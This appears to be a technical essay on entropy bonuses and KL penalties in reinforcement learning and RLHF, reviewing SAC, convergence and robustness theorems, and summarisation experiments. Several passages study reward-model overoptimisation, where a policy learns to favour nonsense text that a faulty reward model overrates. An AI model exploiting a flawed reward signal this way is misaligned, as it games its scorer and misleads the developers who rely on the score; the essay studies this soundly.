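A bonus on the current step and the maximum-entropy objective produce different policies when one choice affects how many options remain. Suppose action A leads to a situation with one possible next action, action B leads to one with four, and all five routes earn the same reward. The current-step bonus makes the policy choose A and B equally often. Under the maximum-entropy objective, B is worth an extra α log 4 because the policy can also randomise over the four next actions, so it chooses B four times in five and takes each of the five routes equally often.

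Haarnoja and colleagues' soft actor-critic (SAC) puts this into practice with neural networks. The critic, a set of networks, estimates Q(s, a), the future reward and entropy that follow an action. The actor, a separate network, is the policy, and training moves its action probabilities towards being proportional to exp(Q/α). SAC also reuses old experience, which TRPO and PPO discard after each round of updates.

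Haarnoja and colleagues ran SAC and several other algorithms five times on each of several simulated robot tasks. SAC matched the others on the easier tasks and did much better on the hardest, including a humanoid with 21 motor commands. They also compared SAC on the humanoid with a variant that used a deterministic policy, had no entropy term and explored by adding fixed noise. This comparison is more informative than the one with PPO, which differs from SAC in many ways besides entropy. The variant's results varied far more from run to run than SAC's. This is decent evidence that learning a random policy stabilises training, although the change from learned to fixed noise may account for part of the difference.

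Ma points out that SAC doesn't quite optimise the objective above, because its Q-function leaves out the entropy of the first step. Ma instead adds the policy's entropy at the next state to the reward, which makes the critic consistent with the objective and lets TRPO and PPO use the same bonus.

For their final tests, Haarnoja and colleagues removed the randomness and had the robot take the average action, which usually earned more. In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) see this practice as a problem for the exploration argument, because if researchers discard the random policy at the end, they probably shouldn't have optimised for it. They add that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce random policies without an entropy term. The first objection is weaker in RLHF, where raters need varied answers during training and developers can still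 remove the randomness from the finished policy. The second is fair, but a policy that is random only because it is still learning will lose that randomness as it learns.

### When the reward changes scale

Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing α by ten. Haarnoja and colleagues tested several reward scales on a simulated four-legged robot. With small rewards, the policy stayed almost uniformly random and learned little. With large ones, it learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and got stuck on poor behaviour. They found that only the reward scale needed tuning, and that its best value differed between tasks.

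In RLHF, retraining the reward model can unintentionally change the scale of its scores. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the model widens the gaps on comparisons it already ranks correctly, so longer training tends to stretch the scores. If the gap between two answers grows from 1 to 2 while α stays at 0.25, the worse answer goes from appearing once in 56 samples to once in nearly 3,000. The policy loses most of the exploration that the entropy bonus provided, even though neither the ranking nor α has changed.

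Normalising the scores cancels any uniform stretch in the reward, but GRPO normalises within each prompt, which can also magnify tiny differences. If fifteen of sixteen answers get the same score and one gets a lower score, dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap about 4, whether it started at 1 or at 0.01. A small entropy bonus gives the most protection when answers nearly tie, and this step makes those near-ties look like clear differences.

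Another solution is to fix the entropy and let the coefficient vary. A later version of SAC, which Ma mentions, adjusts α automatically in this way. The developer chooses a target entropy, and after each update the algorithm compares it with the policy's actual entropy:

log α ← log α + λ · (H_target − H(π)),

where λ is a small step size. The coefficient rises while the policy is too narrow and falls while it is too random. For two answers with a reward gap of 1, a target of 0.325 nats (a 0.9/0.1 policy) brings α to about 0.46. If the reward model doubles the gap, α settles at 0.91 and the policy ends up where it was. (For a robot the target may be negative, since a Gaussian's entropy drops below zero when its spread is under about 0.24.)

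This solves the scaling problem, but the developer still has to choose a target entropy. If a prompt has one right answer and one wrong one, a target of 0.325 nats makes the policy give the wrong answer one time in ten. Setting the target as an average over many prompts helps, because the policy can then be certain on some and varied on others. The adjustment also takes time to restore variety to a policy that has already collapsed. If the policy gives two answers with probabilities 0.999 and 0.001, and a reward gap of 1 still favours the common answer, its entropy doesn't begin to rise until α passes 0.145.

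### Gains without exploration

Policies often learn faster with an entropy bonus, which researchers usually attribute to better exploration. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) looked for a different explanation. They placed an agent in one corner of a five-by-five grid, with a good reward in one neighbouring corner and a slightly better one in the other. They calculated the policy gradient exactly instead of estimating it from samples, so the agent couldn't fail just because it never visited the better corner.

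Training still ended at the inferior reward from about 25% of random starting points, but never did with an entropy bonus that decayed during training. Ahmed and colleagues traced the failures to the shape of the objective, which was almost flat around the inferior solution, with a valley of worse policies between that solution and the better one. Adding entropy tilted the flat region, so that many small changes to the policy improved the objective.

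They next studied three simulated robots, Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah. They set the spread of a Gaussian policy by hand and tested the trained policies with the randomness switched off. On Hopper and Walker, the more random policies had final average rewards two to eight times those of policies with a spread of 0.1. The best learning rate was also ten times higher at a spread of 1 than at 0.1. The curvature of the objective fluctuated less when the policy was more random, which would explain why larger steps were safe. On HalfCheetah, the spread made little difference to the curvature or the final reward.

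Ma disputes the HalfCheetah result, having found that adding entropy to the reward clearly improved performance on that task. The two findings may be compatible, because Ahmed and colleagues held the randomness fixed, while Ma's policies were rewarded for randomness and could vary it from state to state.

The grid experiment gives stronger evidence than the robot experiments that a bonus can help without improving sampling. On the robots, a wider spread changes both the objective and the actions the policy tries, and five runs per setting can't separate the two effects. Faster learning with a bonus in RLHF therefore doesn't show that the policy tried more kinds of answer or that the reward model received better data.

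Another problem with the smoothing explanation, raised by Eysenbach and Levine, is that an easier objective is useful only if its solution is also good for the original one. Decaying the bonus, as Ahmed and colleagues did on the grid, deals with this by returning to the original objective before training ends.

### How fast training converges

In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved what had already been observed, that entropy speeds up training. Their proofs cover policies that store a separate raw score for every action in every situation and follow the exact gradient of a fixed reward.

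Without a bonus, the shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. For a single choice among K actions, starting from equal probabilities, it is at most 5K²/t. It is also eventually at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards, so a better proof couldn't make the rate any faster. With a bonus, the shortfall shrinks exponentially, at least as fast as a constant times

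exp(−2αηc · t),

where η is the learning rate and c is the smallest probability that any action has at any point in training.

Exponential convergence can still be very slow if c is small. The theorem requires η ≤ 1/α, so the guaranteed shortfall can shrink by a factor of at most exp(2c) per update, and c can't exceed the smallest probability in the policy that training converges to. For two answers with rewards of 1 and 0, the guaranteed shortfall halves about every three updates at α = 0.5, but only about every 7,600 at α = 0.1. The bonus gives fast convergence when it is large enough to keep every answer reasonably common.

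The starting point also affects how long training takes. Mei and colleagues trained a policy without a bonus on three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, it came close to the best policy within 100 updates. They then swapped the first two probabilities, so that the second-best action began ahead of the best. The policy moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. The cause is again the weak gradient on a rare action. In some problems with many situations, the time needed grows exponentially, according to the 2023 survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*.

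The survey also describes a stronger alternative to the entropy bonus, the log barrier, which penalises probabilities more and more steeply as they approach zero. In the two-answer example, adding 0.1 · (log π(A) + log π(B)) to the reward keeps the worse answer at about one sample in 11, compared with one in 22,000 for an entropy bonus with the same coefficient. The log barrier therefore puts a floor under the worse answer's probability, but it also makes the policy give bad answers regularly.

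Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, obtained a rate that doesn't depend on the smallest probability. Natural policy gradient rescales each step according to how much it changes the policy's probabilities, and TRPO is a close relative. For a single choice, the update is

π_new(a) ∝ π_old(a)^(1 − ηα) · exp(η · r(a)).

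Each update multiplies the policy's log-odds by 1 − ηα and adds η times the reward gap. The policy's distance from the optimum, measured in log-probabilities, is therefore also multiplied by 1 − ηα at each update. With α = 0.1 and η = 1, the distance halves about every seven updates, whereas the guarantee for the ordinary gradient needed thousands.

Cen and colleagues compare this with the best general guarantee for natural policy gradient without a bonus. The number of updates needed to get within ε of the optimum grows as log(1/ε) with a bonus and as 1/ε without one. The bonus doesn't account for all of this difference. In the two-answer case, natural policy gradient without a bonus adds η to the log-odds at every update, so the probability of the worse answer already shrinks exponentially. There, the bonus mainly limits how strongly the policy favours the better answer, since the log-odds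 level off at 1/α.

*Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) extends the exponential convergence rate to policies that share weights across situations, up to an error that depends on how well those weights can represent the problem. It covers only linear functions, which are much simpler than the neural networks used in RLHF.

The proofs by Mei and colleagues and by Cen and colleagues mostly assume that the algorithm has exact gradients or exact values for every action, so it can't miss a rare answer, as often happens when training on real batches. Cen and colleagues also allow for errors in the estimated values, and find that training converges at the same speed until it reaches a residual error proportional to them. But their bound on those errors has to hold for every action, including any the policy has stopped sampling.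 Mei and colleagues acknowledge that entropy encourages a kind of exploration that "is not sensitive to epistemic uncertainty". It makes the policy more random without directing it towards the answers we know least about.

### The price of a permanent bonus

The fast rates all describe convergence to the best policy for the objective with the bonus, which is not the best policy for the reward alone. Cen and colleagues bound the difference in total reward by α · log K/(1 − γ), where K is the number of actions and γ the discount rate. For a single choice between two answers at α = 0.5, the bound is 0.35 and the actual loss is 0.12. To get within ε of the best total reward, a developer has to reduce α in proportion to ε. If the learning rate stays fixed, the number of updates then grows roughly with 1/ε again, and most of the theoretical speed advantage disappears. Keeping that advantage requires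 raising the learning rate as α falls.

The usual approach is to start with a bonus and remove it later. Mei and colleagues analyse a two-stage version that trains with the bonus until the best action is also the most likely one, then switches it off. The first stage can take a number of updates proportional to exp(1/α), which is again a reason to use a large coefficient α. In Ma's experiments on HalfCheetah and Swimmer, decaying coefficients did better than constant ones and large initial coefficients hurt performance, though a small constant coefficient also worked fairly well.

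Decaying the entropy bonus suits a fixed reward, because exploration is no longer useful once the policy has found the best action. The same schedule is unreliable for a developer who expects to retrain the reward model. If the bonus reaches zero before then, the policy may already have stopped producing answers that the new reward model would score highly. But keeping the bonus on lowers the policy's average reward in every round, because the policy continues to sample lower-scoring answers.

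## What theory proves about entropy when rewards change

A permanent entropy bonus slightly reduces the reward earned in every round of training. Theorists have proved two kinds of results about its benefits when the reward changes. Robustness theorems guarantee a minimum reward for a fixed policy when the reward changes within certain limits. Regret theorems bound the total reward a policy loses while it adapts to a changing reward. Neither guarantee implies the other, and a policy that is safe against small errors in the reward can still need hundreds of updates to recover when the reward reverses.

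### A game against an adversary

Suppose a developer picks a policy, and an imaginary adversary who has seen it then picks a reward function, from a limited set, that makes the policy earn as little as possible. In 2019 Eysenbach and Levine proved that the policy's reward in this worst case equals the maximum-entropy objective. For a single choice among answers,

Σ π(a) r(a) + α · H(π) = min over q of Σ π(a) · [r(a) − α log q(a)],

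where q can be any probability distribution over the answers. The sum −Σ π(a) log q(a) is smallest when q equals π, and its value there is H(π), which proves the identity. The worst reward in the set is therefore r(a) − α log π(a).

This adversary is oddly generous. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so every reward in the set is at least as high as the original. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, fixed this by replacing the entropy with the KL divergence from a reference distribution μ. If μ is uniform over K answers, H(π) equals log K − KL(π ‖ μ), so the best policy stays the same and only a constant changes. The adversary now subtracts an amount Δ(a) from each answer's reward, and may choose any amounts that satisfy

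Σ μ(a) · exp(Δ(a)/α) ≤ 1.

For every allowed choice of Δ, the policy's expected reward is at least Σ π(a) r(a) − α · KL(π ‖ μ). The worst choice is Δ(a) = α log(π(a)/μ(a)), which lowers the reward of answers that the policy gives more often than μ does and raises the reward of those it gives less often.

Suppose two answers have rewards of 1 and 0, μ is uniform and α = 0.5. The best policy gives the better answer 88% of the time. The adversary does the most damage by lowering that answer's reward by 0.28 and raising the other's by 0.72, which leaves both at 0.717. The policy then earns 0.717 whichever answer it gives, the least it can earn under any allowed reward. A policy that always gave the better answer would be guaranteed only about 0.65, because the adversary could raise the reward of the answer the policy never gives and so be allowed to cut the better answer's reward by almost 0.35.

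| α | Share of the better answer | Limit on cuts to its reward | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 0.007 | 0.993 |

A larger coefficient allows for larger changes in the reward but guarantees less. With α = 0.01, the value used in most of the 2017 robot experiments, the guarantee covers cuts of less than a hundredth of the gap between the two answers. Researchers briefly disagreed about the direction of this effect, because Eysenbach and Levine's version of the constraint omits the reference distribution μ and seems to imply that stronger regularisation can make a policy less robust. Brekelmans and colleagues showed that this paradox disappears once the constraint includes μ.

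Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved more generally that, for any concave objective, the policy that maximises the regularised objective is also optimal for the worst-case reward. This result is weaker than it sounds, because other policies can also be optimal for that reward. In the example, both answers are worth 0.717 under the worst-case reward, so every policy is optimal for it, including a collapsed one. The same thing happens in tasks with several steps. Brekelmans and colleagues found that in a small grid world, the worst-case reward made all actions in each square equally good.

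In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) trained policies on four simulated control tasks and scored them on the worst-case reward, r − log π. Only the policies trained with an entropy term did well. The average of −log π is the entropy, so this score is reward plus entropy, the same objective those policies were trained to maximise. Their test with a robot inserting a peg into a hole is more informative. After training, they searched for the most damaging new position for the hole. Both kinds of policy succeeded nearly every time after small moves, but only the maximum-entropy policy, which had learned many routes to the hole, still succeeded after moves of 1.5 or 2 cm. Neither policy succeeded after larger moves. They also stress that robustness appears only with relatively large entropy coefficients.

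### Why a reversal breaks the guarantee

Brekelmans and colleagues suggest that a developer could translate uncertainty about a reward into regularisation, and they list learning from human preferences among the applications. The allowed set is a poor fit for that application. Its constraint forces the average of Δ under μ below zero unless every Δ is zero, so on that average the adversary has to add more reward than it removes. A retrained reward model is therefore outside the set at any α if it lowers the better answer's score by 0.1 and leaves the other unchanged, or if it swaps the two scores. After a swap, the 88% policy earns 0.12, far below its guarantee of 0.717.

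A swap enters the set only if both rewards also rise. At α = 0.5, a rise of about 0.66 is enough, making the rewards 0.66 and 1.66. The policy then earns 0.78 and the guarantee holds, though the best policy would earn 1.66. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so the extra 0.66 has no meaning in RLHF. The guarantee concerns the absolute level of reward, but after a reversal the developer cares about how far the policy falls short of the best available answer.

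The 2019 paper also covers a setting closer to trial and error, in which the policy keeps trying until it produces a target answer, without knowing which answer that is. A policy that gives the target with probability p needs 1/p tries on average. Eysenbach and Levine showed that the fixed policy with the lowest average number of tries gives each answer in proportion to the square root of its chance of being the target. An entropy bonus with α = 1 produces this policy if the reward is half the logarithm of that chance. With chances of 0.9 and 0.1, the best policy is 0.75/0.25 and needs 1.6 tries on average. A policy that always gave the likelier answer would never succeed in one case out of ten.

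But a policy that remembered its failures would switch after the first miss and need only 1.1 tries. Randomness does well in this problem partly because the policy isn't allowed to learn, and the robustness theorems also assume a fixed policy. They bound the reward that policy gets before retraining, but not how quickly retraining would improve it.

### Regret against the best answer at each moment

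Suppose answer A gets a reward of 1 and answer B gets 0 for 1,000 rounds, and the rewards then swap for another 1,000. A policy that always chooses A gets a total reward of 1,000. Its static regret, the usual measure in this field, is zero because no single answer would have done better over all 2,000 rounds. Its dynamic regret, which compares it with the best answer in each round, is 1,000.

Dynamic regret can't stay small if the best answer changes every round, so the bounds depend on the number of switches. In *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) call a closely related count the "hardness" of a sequence and note that their bounds become trivial as hardness approaches the number of rounds.

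The standard algorithm, exponential weights, is the natural policy gradient update without a bonus:

π_new(a) ∝ π_old(a) · exp(η · r(a)).

Assume for now that the algorithm sees every answer's reward in every round. With two answers, each round adds η times the reward gap to the log-odds, so the policy depends on each answer's total reward since the start of training. At η = 0.1, the log-odds in favour of A reach 100 after 1,000 rounds, and B's probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. After the swap, the log-odds fall by 0.1 per round, so the two answers become equally likely only after another 1,000 rounds, the same time B spent falling behind. A larger step size doesn't help, because at η = 1 the log-odds fall ten times as fast but start ten times as high.

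(The terminology can mislead here. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, follow convention in describing exponential weights as mirror descent "with an entropic regularizer". That regulariser penalises KL divergence from the previous policy, much as a trust region limits it. It doesn't reward randomness.)

### Three ways to shorten the memory

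A simple remedy is to give every answer a minimum probability. *Tracking the Best Linear Predictor* (Herbster and Warmuth, 2001) proves guarantees for changing targets by moving the algorithm's weights back into a chosen region after each round. Here that region is all policies that give each answer a probability of at least 0.01. The log-odds then cannot exceed ln 99, or 4.6, so a policy at that limit reaches even odds after 46 rounds if its log-odds fall by 0.1 per round.

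Fixed share, which dates from *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998), mixes a small uniform component into the policy after every update. For example, with two answers it can multiply each updated probability by 0.98 and then add 0.01. This has a stronger effect than the hard minimum, because B receives its share in every round and loses only about a tenth of its probability in each. B therefore settles at about 9.5% while A is the better answer, and the two answers become equally likely just 18 rounds after the swap. The policy recovers faster, but while A is better it loses nearly ten times as much reward as under the hard minimum.

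The third remedy is the entropy-regularised update that Cen and colleagues analysed. It maximises reward plus α times entropy, minus a penalty on KL divergence from the previous policy. Because it shrinks the old log-odds by a factor of 1 − ηα in every round, the policy gradually forgets. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.2, each round multiplies the log-odds by 0.98 and adds 0.1 times the reward gap. They level off at 1/α = 5, where B has a probability of 0.67%. After the swap, the log-odds after t more rounds are

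−5 + 10 · 0.98ᵗ,

which falls below zero in round 35. The general formula is approximately ln 2/(ηα) rounds, however long the old reward lasted, provided the policy had time to settle. The table gives the number of rounds to parity for a policy that starts from even odds.

| Rounds under the old reward | No regularisation | Minimum of 0.01 | Bonus, α = 0.2 | Bonus, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
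| 100 | 100 | 46 | 31 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 46 | 35 | 490 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 46 | 35 | 693 |

With α = 0.2, the bonus makes the policy give the worse answer less often before the swap than the minimum probability does, and recover sooner afterwards. This is because the bonus keeps pushing the policy towards even odds until it reaches them. In the first round after the swap, the bonus doubles the speed of the change, whereas the minimum has no effect once B's probability has risen above it. Once B is the more likely answer, the bonus pushes against it. B takes 159 rounds to reach a probability of 99% with the bonus, and 92 with the minimum.

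Even a coefficient of 0.01 halves the recovery time after 1,000 rounds. This benefit is only theoretical, because B's probability has by then fallen to about 10⁻²⁸ and no real batch would contain B.

### What the regret theorems add

The swap is a single, convenient case. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved bounds for any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1, including one that an adversary designs. For a hard minimum probability f, with K answers, T rounds and S switches, dynamic regret is at most

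(ln K)/η + S · ln(1/f)/η + (η/8 + K · f) · T.

The first term accounts for the regret from learning from scratch, and the second for the regret from the switches. With f = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the second term is 46 per switch, the same as the recovery time above. The last term accounts for the regret from the step size and from the answers that the minimum probability forces the policy to give. In the 2,000-round example, the bound is 118, and the actual regret is about 72 with the minimum probability and about 1,000 without it.

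For fixed share, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found nearly the same bound. With the best settings, it grows roughly as √(S · T), times a logarithmic factor. Choosing those settings requires the developer to guess the number of switches in advance. Herbster and Warmuth had already obtained a bound that grows only with the number of switches, the logarithm of the number of answers, and the logarithm of the loss of the best sequence of answers, and not with the number of rounds.

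These theorems cover minimum probabilities and mixing, and the entropy bonus has a similar effect through a different mechanism. The 35-round figure comes from solving the update for one clean swap, so it isn't a guarantee for arbitrary rewards. The bonus works by making the log-odds a discounted sum of past reward gaps, in which a gap from 35 rounds ago counts half as much as the latest one.

### When the algorithm sees only the chosen answer

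The bounds get much worse if the algorithm learns the reward of only the answer it gives. Auer and colleagues studied this case with an algorithm called Exp3, which gives each of K answers a probability of at least γ/K. It divides each observed reward by the probability of the answer that earned it, so that rewards from rare answers count for more and the estimates are right on average. They explain the minimum probability by noting that an answer may earn little at first and a lot later, and an algorithm that had stopped giving that answer would miss the change. This case is very similar to a shifting reward.

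An algorithm can keep sampling an answer and still adapt slowly when its reward changes. Consider Exp3 on the two-answer swap with γ = 0.02, so that B always has a probability of at least 0.01. Before the swap, the log of A's weight gains 0.01 per round on B's on average, so A leads by 10 after 1,000 rounds. After the swap, the algorithm tries B about once in 100 rounds, and each early success adds about 1 to the log of B's weight. B therefore catches up by 0.01 per round on average and needs about 1,000 rounds, the same as with no exploration. The minimum probability lets the algorithm detect that B has improved, but the old evidence still counts in full towards its weights. The entropy-regularised update keeps B available and also discounts that evidence.

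Exp3 has a guarantee only against the best single answer. For changing targets, Auer and colleagues use a more general algorithm, Exp3.S, whose expected regret grows as √(S · K · T · ln(KT)) if the developer sets a limit S on the hardness in advance, and as S · √(K · T · ln(KT)) otherwise. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(K · T), even when each answer's reward distribution never changes. The number of answers, K, now appears outside the logarithm. With ten answers the difference is tolerable, but when K exceeds T, the Exp3.S bound is larger than the total reward available, so any algorithm would satisfy it.

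### Policies that take several steps

A robot chooses many actions per episode, and each one affects the situations it meets later. If the environment itself stays fixed, the shortfall of a policy π from a better policy π* splits into separate choices:

V(π*) − V(π) = Σₕ E[ Σₐ (π*(a | s) − π(a | s)) · Q(s, a) ],

where V is the expected reward of an episode, h counts its steps, the average is over situations that π* would reach, and Q is the future reward under π. So an algorithm can run fixed share separately in every situation, with Q in place of the reward.

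Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that fixed share, with suitable settings, loses at most √((τ/2) · ln(eKτ)) against the best answer over any stretch of up to τ rounds. Combining this with the formula for V gives a limit on the loss between two reward changes, for episodes of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each:

H² · √((τ/2) · ln(eKτ)).

For two actions, ten steps and 1,000 episodes between changes, this comes to about 6,600 out of a possible 10,000, which guarantees little. With 100,000 episodes between changes, it is about 81,000 out of a possible million.

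The argument assumes that the environment responds to actions in the same way throughout, that the algorithm knows the whole new reward function after each episode, and that it computes Q exactly for every action in every situation. Writing an answer to a single prompt satisfies the first assumption better than most tasks do, because adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text, even after the reward model is retrained. The last assumption cannot hold for a language model, because there are far too many partial texts to compute Q separately for each one.

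### How much of this carries over to RLHF

RLHF training code scores only the answers that the policy generates, usually a handful per prompt, even though the reward model could score any text. The favourable results therefore don't directly apply, because they assume that the algorithm sees every answer's reward. In the running example with α = 0.2, B has a probability of 0.67% when the rewards swap, and about 35% of batches of 64 contain it. The update can't act on B's new score in the other batches, so the figure of 35 rounds is optimistic.

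Developers could move closer to the favourable case by storing answers from earlier training and rescoring them whenever they retrain the reward model. This takes computation but no human effort, and would immediately show whether an abandoned answer now scores well. To train on those answers, the algorithm would have to correct for how rarely the current policy produces them. Rescoring would still give no information about answers that have never been generated.

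Recovery time also depends on the kind of gradient. The 35-round figure assumes the natural policy gradient, whose updates to the log-odds don't shrink as the policy narrows. Even with exact rewards for both answers, an ordinary policy gradient with the same η and α, starting from the same log-odds of 5, needs about 450 updates to reach parity. Without the bonus, it needs about 790. The bonus still helps, but much less than the formula ln 2/(ηα) suggests.

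The number of possible answers causes a deeper problem. Suppose a prompt has 10¹⁵ of them, one earning 1 and the rest 0. An entropy bonus makes the best answer exp(1/α) times as likely as any other. With α = 0.2 that ratio is only 148, and the other answers are so numerous that the policy would almost never give the best one. The policy gives it at least half the time only if α is below about 0.029, which raises the recovery time ln 2/(ηα) to at least 240 rounds at η = 0.1. Recovery is also slow with a minimum probability. If the policy spreads 2% of its probability evenly over all the answers, a new best answer needs about 385 rounds to overtake the old one at the same η. Encouragingly, recovery times grow only with the logarithm of the number of answers, but this again depends on seeing every answer's reward.

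Most of those 10¹⁵ texts would also be gibberish, so keeping them all available adds almost no text that a later reward model would score highly.

Dynamic regret also takes the reward model's scores as the truth, so a policy that closely follows a faulty model still has low regret.

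## The case for staying close to a reference model instead

An entropy bonus doesn't favour readable text over gibberish. The reward model doesn't always do so either, because it was trained on comparisons of mostly readable answers and may score gibberish almost arbitrarily. RLHF for language models has therefore relied on a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from a frozen reference model. The penalty includes an entropy bonus, so it also encourages variety, but mainly among answers that are already reasonably probable under the reference model.

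### How the penalty became standard

Two years after the robot experiments, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, including Christiano, applied RLHF to the language model GPT-2. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gives three reasons for adding a KL penalty. The penalty works as an entropy bonus, keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and keeps the text coherent when raters judge only its style.

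*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when the penalty is too weak, by training several summarisers on one reward model with penalties of different strengths. The further a policy moved from the reference model, the higher the reward model scored its summaries, but human ratings rose at first and then fell. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the penalty again for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The paper says the penalty is meant to limit overoptimisation and does not give exploration as a reason.

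The coefficient β usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1, according to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. Implementations apply the penalty in different places. Lambert explains that PPO subtracts a penalty from the reward at each token, while RLOO, a simpler algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the total penalty for each answer from that answer's score. GRPO adds the penalty to the training loss as a separate term instead of including it in the reward.

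### An entropy bonus plus a charge for unlikely text

For a single choice among answers, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

J(π) = Σ π(a) · [r(a) + β log π_ref(a)] + β · H(π).

The KL penalty is therefore an entropy bonus with coefficient β, combined with a charge of −β log π_ref(a) on each answer. The charge is close to zero for an answer the reference model nearly always gives, and at β = 0.1 it is 1.38 for one it gives once in a million samples. Putting the adjusted reward into the earlier formula for the best policy under an entropy bonus gives

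π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β).

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves both the split and the optimum. The formula is easiest to use as a statement about two answers:

log(π(a)/π(b)) = log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β.

Suppose answers A and B are both good and score 1, while C is nonsense that the reward model wrongly scores 1.2. The reference model gives them probabilities of about 0.9, 0.1 and 0.000001. With only an entropy bonus and α = 0.1, C is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as either good answer, so the best policy gives it 79% of the time. With a KL penalty instead and β = 0.1, the adjusted rewards are 0.99 for A, 0.77 for B and −0.18 for C, so the best policy gives C about 0.0007% of the time.

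This protection depends heavily on β, even within the usual range.

| Coefficient (α or β) | Share of C, entropy bonus alone | Share of C, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% | 0.0007% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.005% |
| 0.02 | 99.99% | 2.2% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 99.8% |

At β = 0.01, the same scoring error outweighs the penalty. C's probability passes 50% once β falls below about 0.0145, where the extra reward of 0.2 equals the full penalty.

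The KL penalty also deals with the enormous number of possible texts, which under an entropy bonus can together take more probability than the best answer. With the penalty, only the total probability of gibberish under the reference model matters. If that total is one in a million and the reward model overrates every gibberish text by 0.2, the policy produces gibberish about 0.0007% of the time, whether there are ten such texts or 10¹⁵.

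All of this assumes the penalty uses KL(π ‖ π_ref), with the policy first. In GRPO, the penalty multiplies each token's gradient by β · (π_ref/π − 1), a formula given in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since been updated. Averaged over the policy's own samples, this is the gradient of a penalty on KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, also note that GRPO may have ended up with this direction by accident. They derive its optimum,

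π(a) = β · π_ref(a) / (Λ − r(a)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-answer example at β = 0.1, this policy gives the nonsense answer half the time. The opposite direction penalises the policy for dropping what the reference model says and barely penalises it for adding something new. GRPO applies the term token by token, and a policy that starts at the reference model might never sample C, so real training needn't end there. But developers who use GRPO's KL term can't assume it gives the protection in the table.

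### Summaries trained with an entropy bonus alone

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested whether an entropy bonus could replace the KL penalty when training a language model. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), which trains a policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons, works well without a reference model, and they showed that its core formula follows from the maximum-entropy objective. This gave them reason to expect that an entropy bonus might be enough.

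They trained models from the Pythia family to summarise posts from TL;DR, a standard dataset, first with one billion and 2.8 billion parameters and, in a later version of the paper, with 6.9 billion. All runs used RLOO and a learned reward model. For the entropy runs, the reward for a summary y was

r(y) − (α/|y|) · log π(y),

where |y| is its length in tokens. Without the division by length, the policy could raise its entropy simply by writing more. They tried six coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5, and compared the results with runs that used a KL penalty with β = 0.05. GPT-4o-mini judged how often each policy's summaries beat the dataset's reference summaries, and the baseline was the model before reinforcement learning.

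| Model | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, lower learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Stable | Overoptimised | Stable at 10⁻⁷, with a better win rate than the baseline |
| 2.8B | Stable | Overoptimised | Overoptimised at 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸, and never beat the baseline |
| 6.9B | Stable | Overoptimised | Stable at 10⁻⁷ |

The lower learning rate, rather than the entropy bonus, kept the successful runs stable, since the 1B model reached a similar win rate at that rate with the entropy coefficient set to zero. The bonus also fell over time in stable runs and rose in overoptimised ones, which counts against the idea that entropy prevents overoptimisation.

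To check whether the entropy bonus was contributing to the problem, Çağatan and Akgün reversed its sign, rewarding the policy for being less random. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where every entropy bonus had failed, the 1B model trained stably with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1, and at 0.05 it did about as well as with a KL penalty. The 2.8B model did not improve stably with any coefficient. The 1B result suggests that rewarding randomness was harmful there, but penalising it isn't a dependable substitute for a reference model.

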